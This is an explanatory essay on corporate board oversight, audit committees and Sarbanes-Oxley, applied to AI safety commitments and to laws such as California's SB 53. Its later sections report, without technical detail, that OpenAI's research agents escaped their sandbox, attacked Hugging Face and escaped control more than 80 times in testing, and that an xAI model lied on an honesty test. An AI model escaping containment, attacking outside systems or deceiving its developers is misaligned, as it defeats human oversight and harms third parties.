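Companies choose their directors, and a company in trouble may bring in outsiders because it is in trouble, which makes it hard to isolate the outsiders' effect on performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided most of this problem by studying companies that new rules forced to add outside directors. Performance improved when outsiders joined the boards of companies that were easy for an outsider to learn about, and got worse when the company was hard to learn about. The researchers judged how easy a company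 was to learn about partly from how many stock analysts covered it and how well those analysts predicted its earnings.

An invented example shows how outsiders on a board can help or hurt a company. Managers propose 100 product launches, of which 80 are sound and would earn $10 million each, and 20 are harmful and would lose $30 million each. Well-informed outsiders block most of the harmful launches, while poorly informed outsiders reject half of all launches because they can't tell which are harmful.

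| Who decides | Sound launches approved | Harmful launches approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 80 | 20 | $200 million gain |
| Well-informed outsiders | 76 | 2 | $700 million gain |
| Poorly informed outsiders | 40 | 10 | $100 million gain |

The poorly informed outsiders are as independent as the well-informed ones, but the company would do better without them. If they approved everything instead, they would only match the managers' result.

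Duchin and colleagues also found that companies tend to choose boards as though they understood this, with fewer outsiders where information is hard to get. A rule that requires the same share of outsiders everywhere will therefore harm some companies. But their study measured company performance, and a board may protect the public at shareholders' expense. If the 20 harmful launches hurt only people outside the company, a board that blocked them would score worse on this measure.

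### Independent on paper

The legal definition of independence covers money and employment but not opinions. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) examines stock analysts who published recommendations about a company and later joined its board as independent directors. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with about 57% of other analysts'. They were also worse than their peers as analysts, which counts against the idea that companies simply picked people who understood their business well.

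The result shows that a company can meet the legal definition of independence and still choose directors who are unlikely to object. A director who has never taken a consulting fee would meet it even if the chief executive chose her because she agrees with him. Few directors are former analysts, so the result can't show how common such appointments are.

A 2003 SEC rule is a small example of a legal duty that companies ignore when nobody checks. It requires them to disclose who proposed a director. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) found that this information was missing for 74% of new independent directors, which they consider a sign of widespread non-compliance. Where companies did disclose it, search firms had proposed 44% of the new directors, existing independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. Given the missing data, those executives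 could have proposed anywhere from 5% to 79% of all new independent directors.

### What audit committees do in their meetings

*The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2009) draws on interviews with 42 members of US audit committees about six areas of their work. It examined whether members monitored managers, as economists assume, or performed rituals that made the company look legitimate, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest. It found both in all six areas. Many members said they tried to monitor the accounts effectively and avoided joining committees that existed for show. Answers differed by whether members had accounting expertise and whether they had joined before or after Sarbanes-Oxley.

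Directors have a reason to describe themselves as diligent, so they are more believable when they admit that some of their work is ritual than when they claim it has substance. The finding also suggests that classifying committees as either "real" or "cosmetic" is too simple, because the same committee may question the finance chief closely about one estimate and then approve the rest of the agenda without discussion.

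*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, by Weickgenannt, Hermanson and Sharma, found that committees spend the most time on monitoring and on the general control environment, such as the tone that managers set, and the least on how information moves through the company and on particular controls over revenue. Oversight was more extensive at companies in regulated industries and at those whose committee members had worked in internal audit. Members with an accounting license reported less oversight. This doesn't necessarily contradict Agrawal and Chadha, because the two studies measured different things. A licensed accountant may need less time to find a problem, or may trust the outside auditors too much.

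Audit committee members felt least effective on technology risk, fraud, other significant risks to the company and the financial crisis, according to a North Carolina State University summary of a 2009 article in the magazine Financial Executive. They also rated the information they received on those subjects as poor. This is what one would expect from Duchin and colleagues' result. It matters for AI because companies often add AI to the audit committee's existing work.

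### Separating the law from everything else

Comparing companies' accounts from before and after 2002 can't isolate the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley. In the same few years, Enron and WorldCom collapsed, their auditor Arthur Andersen went out of business, and the stock exchanges rewrote their own rules. Any of these events could have made managers more careful.

Researchers therefore looked for similar companies that the law treated differently. They found them under Section 404, which requires the annual report on controls. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay compliance, and foreign companies with less than $700 million in such shares could delay the auditor's attestation. A company with $74 million in such shares is much like one with $76 million, but only the larger one had to comply at once.

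Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the cutoffs for compliance and found that those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. The law also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. The result applies to companies near the cutoffs during the first and most expensive years, so it is weak evidence about large ones. Share prices also leave out part of the benefit, since companies that never had to comply gain too if cautious accounts at many companies make investors trust the whole market more.

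The comparison weakens if companies can choose their side of the line. A company just above $75 million can buy back shares or encourage insiders to buy them, since only outsiders' shares count. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Dharmapala, 2016) treats an unusually large cluster of companies just below the line as a sign that managers are avoiding the law, and infers the cost they expect from what they do to stay there. If a company gives up $2 million of value to avoid the requirement, its managers must expect compliance to cost at least that much. The estimate reflects managers' expectations, which may be too high, and any private reasons they have for keeping auditors away.

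### What section 404 achieved

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, under which Siemens later paid its penalty, already required listed companies to have controls that gave reasonable assurance of accurate accounts. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, stress that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not raise this standard. Section 404 made companies disclose weaknesses in their controls and relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to make companies act on them.

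For 25 years, the duty existed without public reports on whether companies met it. Larger companies first had to obtain auditors' opinions on their controls for 2004, and roughly one in six received an adverse opinion. Many others had spent the previous year repairing their controls, so the number with weak controls before the law was probably higher. The case suggests that many companies fail to meet a written duty when they don't have to report on it regularly, and that most of them can meet it within a few years once they have to publish the results.

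In a 2008 article, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and three colleagues followed companies that had disclosed weak controls. These companies had larger abnormal accruals, both positive and negative, than companies with sound controls. Managers who want to deceive investors usually inflate profits, so errors in both directions suggest that weak controls mostly let honest mistakes through. When an outside auditor confirmed that a company had repaired its controls, its accruals improved compared with those of companies that had not made repairs. This is better evidence than a comparison of good and bad companies, because the controls and the accounts changed together at the same companies. But a company that repairs its controls may also have replaced its finance staff, so the controls may not explain all of the improvement.

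Accounting researchers have also estimated the effects of Congress exempting small companies from the auditor's attestation. From 2007 to 2014, these companies saved $388 million in audit fees. Some of them probably reported ineffective controls as effective, and because they did not fix the weaknesses, they earned about $719 million less from their operations. The misreporting also delayed a $935 million loss in their market value.

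The two larger figures should not be added together, because the $719 million is a loss to the companies, while the $935 million mostly concerns who bears a loss and when. An investor who sold before the bad news gained what the buyer lost. Counting only the $719 million, the exemption cost nearly twice what it saved. However, the estimate depends on a prediction of which companies had weaknesses they hid, since these can't be observed. Shareholders of every exempt company received the savings, but shareholders of only a few bore the losses, which helps explain why exemption is popular with companies.

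### The costs, and why the argument continues

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised audit costs at companies of every size, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*. Small companies already paid more in proportion to their revenue, and the gap widened afterwards, especially for those that had to comply with section 404. Much of an audit's cost is fixed. If a basic review of controls costs $500,000, that is 1% of revenue for a $50 million company and 0.01% for a $5 billion one.

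Regulators reduced the Act's burden in 2007. The federal board that oversees auditors had first issued a detailed standard that made them trace transactions through each system. Its new standard let them concentrate on the riskiest controls and combine the review with the ordinary audit. Compliance became cheaper as auditors learned which checks mattered, and in a later SEC survey most respondents said the changes had cut their annual costs by at least a quarter. Coates and Srinivasan point out that Congress had planned for this by giving the board the power to loosen its own rules.

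Coates and Srinivasan conclude that researchers still can't say whether the Act was worth its cost. The quality of accounts seems to have improved, and most informed observers, including company officers, thought the Act brought benefits, but the evidence that it caused the improvement is weak. They estimate that measuring the benefits or the indirect costs, such as companies taking fewer risks, is at least ten times as hard as measuring the direct costs. Companies have invoices for their audit fees but no record of any frauds the law prevented, so its critics can cite figures that its defenders usually lack.

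If the SEC adopted its proposal to raise the attestation threshold to $2 billion, researchers could compare much larger companies on either side of the new line. Their findings would help settle the question, but only after the SEC had made its decision.

### The directors' duty of oversight

In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In the Caremark case of 1996, a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, and wrote that failed oversight was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

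Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the test in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore the information it provides. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing that the system was careless or badly designed is not enough to prove a breach.

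The court applied the first part of the test in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, which a lower court had thought sufficient. The Supreme Court disagreed because the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the board. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

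Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claims go ahead. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The directors had largely treated the first crash as a publicity problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

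Judges dismiss most shareholder lawsuits over board oversight early because shareholders need detailed evidence of bad faith before they can question witnesses. Shareholders often look for that evidence in board minutes, which Delaware law lets them request. In the Blue Bell case, the evidence was that the minutes did not mention food safety. Cases that survive usually settle, so directors almost never pay a judgment from their own pockets.

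Directors may lose more from damage to their reputations than from legal liability. Srinivasan's *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* followed directors of companies that had overstated their earnings and found that they lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. Members of the audit committee lost more, as did directors of companies with worse errors. Some may have given up those seats to deal with the crisis, but a comparison with similar companies gave the same result. Directors can suffer this penalty without proof of bad faith, but only after a public failure, so they escape it if their company avoids one by luck.

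It is uncertain how far the duty extends to AI. A developer whose main product is a powerful model would struggle to argue that the model's safety is not mission critical. But Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. In 2009, one dismissed most claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen mortgage losses. Because a voluntary promise to test for bias is not a law, a board that lets managers drop it has not necessarily breached its duty.

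The test also rewards procedure, because a board that puts AI on its agenda every quarter has a good defense even if the discussion is shallow. Krawiec criticizes this kind of incentive in other areas of law. The second part of the test works against this, because a board that ignores a list of overrides is in a worse position than one that got a vague briefing. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to senior managers within their own areas. A chief safety officer who knows that teams bypass the gate may therefore have a legal reason to tell the board.

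### What boards do about AI

Companies now say much more about their boards' oversight of AI. EY's 2025 review of annual filings by Fortune 100 companies found that 48% named AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that had assigned AI oversight to a board committee, often the audit committee, rose from 11% to 40%. The increase seems too rapid to reflect a change in what directors do. A company can quickly add AI to a committee's charter, and Grant Thornton's survey suggests that few boards do much more.

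Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that large companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI outperformed their peers by about 11 percentage points in return on equity. Success may have led to the boards' knowledge, because successful technology companies attract directors who know about technology. The study also measured profitability, not the enforcement of controls, and a board can understand AI well enough to make money from it without checking whether any models skipped their required tests.

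No study has yet linked the makeup of a board to whether it enforces the company's AI commitments, so any lesson has to be drawn by analogy from accounting. The finding about expertise probably transfers best. A director who can tell a good AI evaluation from a poor one should be harder to mislead, just as a former finance chief is harder to mislead about accruals. But nobody certifies expertise in AI safety, and the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the developers or own shares in them. A developer could easily find a respected researcher for its board who already agrees with its plans, much as the companies in *Hiring Cheerleaders* found favorable analysts.

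Duchin and colleagues' result about information should apply even more strongly to AI companies. Outside directors see accounts in a standard form every quarter, and many analysts comment on them. Test results for an unreleased model have no standard form, and nobody outside the company may have seen them. Boards also meet only every month or two, while an agent's misbehavior at OpenAI in September lasted less than three hours. Directors can't usefully decide individual cases that quickly, but they can choose who decides, approve the threshold in advance, and read a list of every exception afterwards. A safety committee such as the one on OpenAI's board needs that list more than another briefing from managers.

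Section 404 worked because an outsider checked the disclosure, "material weakness" had an agreed meaning, and investors cared about what was disclosed. An AI disclosure would lack most of this at first. It could start with facts that an ordinary auditor can confirm, such as how many systems a company released in the past year, how many it blocked at the release gate, and how many it released by exception. A company could improve these numbers by loosening its thresholds, so it would also have to disclose each change to the thresholds. Investors may not care much about harm to people who own no shares, in which case customers or regulators would have to react to the disclosure for it to work.

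The argument over the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to AI governance with little change. Managers can estimate the cost of a delayed launch, but nobody can identify an accident that the delay prevented. The small-company problem is different for AI, because the developers of the most dangerous models are large and can afford audits, although a start-up with one AI governance officer can't. The exemption studies suggest limiting outside checks to companies whose systems could do serious harm, since most small companies that avoided the attestation apparently had no problems to conceal. Revenue would be a poor way to identify the companies that need checks, because a small developer can release a dangerous model.

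## Laws that turn AI commitments into duties

Section 404 changed companies' behavior by making them report on a duty they already had. Lawmakers have begun to do something similar for AI, mostly by letting developers write their own safety rules and penalizing those who break them. A government can also act against a broken promise without any AI law, by treating the promise as a false statement to customers.

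### False promises as deception

US consumer-protection law bans misleading statements to customers. If the imaginary lender advertises that it tests its credit models for bias and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general can sue over the advertisement. The lender could then either start testing or remove the claim.

Companies usually change their internal controls as part of a settlement. In 2012 the FTC finalized an order against Facebook after accusing it of misleading users about privacy. In 2019 the agency accused the company of breaking that order. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch, document its decisions, and have its chief executive certify compliance every quarter. The review resembles an approval gate, but Facebook's own staff still decide how much risk is acceptable.

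California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up when a company makes the same misleading statement many times. In 2022 an appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with a $302 million penalty under this law and a related one because of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

### California's publish-and-follow rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to state how they manage risk. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest rules for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or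 over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, reviews them before release, and ensures that staff follow the process. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law also gives these companies smaller duties. Before or when they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that staff use internally. They must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers or violations, and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports. Every quarter, they must share these reports with officers and directors, except any accused in them. Under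 a similar rule, the Siemens lawyer's warning might have reached people other than the finance chief.

An earlier case shows the gap SB 53 was meant to close. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Critics could only complain then, but today the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether xAI had followed its framework.

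Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which include dropping independent audits planned for 2030, cutting the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excusing false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the earlier example, a company would lose $30 million by delaying a risky model and an expected $10 million by releasing it. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million penalty would raise the expected cost of release to only $11 million, so the company would still release the model. The original $10 million penalty would not have been enough either.

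The audits mattered because someone has to check whether a company follows its framework. ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law more favorably, as a way for companies to use their technical knowledge to design safeguards while officials check their claims, but it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

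California's AI law requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. State senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers that gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

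### What happened to the first complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyber risk. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

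OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not, though it acknowledged having no definitive test for that ability. It conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have read its rule correctly, but it settled on that reading when it already had a model to release.

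In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new allegation concerned risk tiers. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, has tiers for different dangers, but the company's safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave none. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

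The dispute depends partly on how firm the promise was. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and sets none for harmful manipulation. A court might therefore accept a safety report without tiers. But SB 53 separately requires companies to summarize the assessments they make under their frameworks. If OpenAI made such assessments, it should have summarized them, and if it made none, it would have to explain how it had followed its framework.

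Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty or a lawsuit under SB 53. After the first complaint, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, but this does not mean the office found that OpenAI had complied.

### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

The table compares the Frontier Governance Framework with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
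|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules for severe harm | Baseline legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Status | Voluntary | The framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks, a wider range of weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Release | Needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Needs remaining risk within "acceptable levels" |
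| Development | Must halt at Critical cyber capability until OpenAI has specified the safeguards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable, with no specific rule on halting |
| Changes | No legal deadline for explaining them | Published with reasons within 30 days and, if material, shown to a board committee |

The legal framework covers more dangers, including harmful manipulation, a version of the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework. The duty to explain changes is also an improvement, because a company can no longer loosen its binding rules without telling anyone.

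The strictest rule, on halting development, appears only in the voluntary document, which OpenAI applied when it slowed work on Astra. If the company had ignored the rule, the attorney general would have had trouble suing for a breach of the legal framework and might instead have had to show that OpenAI had misled the public. A lawyer could still argue that the two documents overlap, because OpenAI says they jointly set out its practices and refers readers to the older one for details of who approves a release.

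The legal framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, so it may not cover the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site.

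From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, a requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own rules, without waiting for a whistleblower. Like internal auditors, they will struggle to assess vague promises, such as keeping risk "acceptable".

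The European Union goes further in assigning work inside the company. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do so. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act. The code's safety chapter assigns four kinds of responsibility:

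- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another suitable body, supervises how the company manages serious risks.
- Ownership: named senior managers are responsible for particular risks.
- Support and monitoring: specialists help the owners and check on them.
- Assurance: internal auditors, or outsiders where appropriate, tell the board or another independent body whether the process works.

This is close to the three lines model with a board committee on top. Signatories also commit to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, to report on it to the EU's AI Office, and in most cases to let independent evaluators test it. Regulators can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. In the risky model example, a fine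 that size would make waiting cheaper than releasing if the chance of detection were above about 3%.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of its EU arrangements. It assigns responsibility to companies instead of people, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible under the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The summary mentions legal and compliance reviews but does not name anyone who provides assurance. OpenAI may have told the AI Office more, but outsiders can't yet tell whether an auditor checks its release gate. Directors of a subsidiary may also find it hard to block a model the parent company has decided to launch.

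### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general had already negotiated stronger terms with OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated social purpose and can raise money from investors. California and Delaware oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to object to the change.

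The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI that October, sets out California's terms. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to California and Delaware. In its view, the most important is that the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

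The nonprofit's board also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year, and OpenAI must notify Delaware before making significant governance changes.

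This committee has more formal independence than anyone else who can stop an OpenAI release. It can block a release, but its approval isn't required, so a model goes out unless the committee steps in. It can act only if it learns of a problem in time, and it depends largely on the company's staff for information. The nonprofit also still has a financial interest in the company, having received a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). One critic told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. No halt ordered by the committee has become public.

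Governments can rarely obtain such terms because few developers need their permission for anything as valuable. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary company and Meta is one itself, so neither has charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Another 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection law, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. Bonta's lawsuit, filed on November 16, is the first large test of whether a court will hold a frontier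 developer to its safety assurances.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but most of the rest has so far only been alleged. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

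The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The choice makes sense because SB 53 did not require a report of the July incident, its penalties are small, and the legal framework has few provisions on research models. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices and also lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other laws.

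A breach of an internal policy is not automatically illegal, but it matters to the deception claim if OpenAI's public statements led people to believe that it followed the policy. To prove this, the state would have to compare those statements with records of what staff did, much as investigators did at Enron and Siemens. Watchdogs like the Midas Project have to work from published safety reports, but the parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's internal documents.

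The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. A public nuisance is an activity that harms or endangers many people, and a court can order those responsible to remove the danger. California used this law against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Whether the law fits an AI laboratory is less clear, because lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger in Bonta's case lies in future experiments.

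OpenAI rejects the suit's premise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports company spokesperson Drew Pusateri's view that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. His reply, as Boone quotes it, describes what OpenAI did after the attack but does not address whether the company had followed its policies before.

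Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties, and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. No court has ruled on the claims. An order would probably matter more than a fine, because OpenAI can rewrite its own policies but could be held in contempt for disobeying a court order.

### New York City's hiring law

The California case may take years, but New York City has already tested a simpler AI duty. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can post a very poor result and keep using the tool.

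For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly, for instance as giving a tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide whether their tools qualify and don't have to publish the decision. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90% complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance", because a missing audit can mean either an exemption or a violation.

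Nearly all the posted audits reported that each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's, the same rule of thumb the imaginary lender uses. Hiring tools may be that fair, but an employer whose audit goes badly can also drop the tool or decide that the law never covered it, and outsiders wouldn't know.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints, yet its 311 helpline misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the 32 companies were not a random sample, but the gap shows that a low number of recorded violations can mean that nobody looked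 carefully. Short and Toffel similarly found that closely watched facilities kept more of their commitments.

SB 53 avoids part of New York City's problem because it defines its scope by computing power and revenue, so a company can't easily argue that the law doesn't apply to it. But its enforcement has the same weakness, because it depends on someone noticing a breach and complaining.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

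A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. The best measurements of this effect come from financial forecasts, which companies publish voluntarily and investors can sue over. In a 2001 article, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies issued more forecasts in the year after a 1995 US law gave honest forecasts more protection from lawsuits. In a 2009 article, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that companies provided less information after being sued. Some of those companies may have disclosed less because they were in trouble, but both results are consistent with companies disclosing less when they face more legal risk.

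The parallel is imperfect because a company can stop issuing forecasts, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Developers can still choose weak wording. OpenAI, for example, used the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and left its rule on halting development out of the legal document. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

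However, liability is at most one reason companies soften their promises, because they were already doing so when nobody could sue over them. OpenAI's "ambiguous" sentence about safeguards dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, although neither law would have enforced it. In February 2026, soon after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it had supported the bill and gave other reasons. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

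The risk is greatest under a rule that punishes only broken promises. The imaginary lender could be sued for missing its 80% threshold, but it would be hard to sue it for failing to "reduce bias where practicable". Lawmakers could rule out such vague wording by requiring every lender to publish a numerical threshold. A lender could still choose a weaker threshold, such as 50%, but its customers and competitors would see the number.
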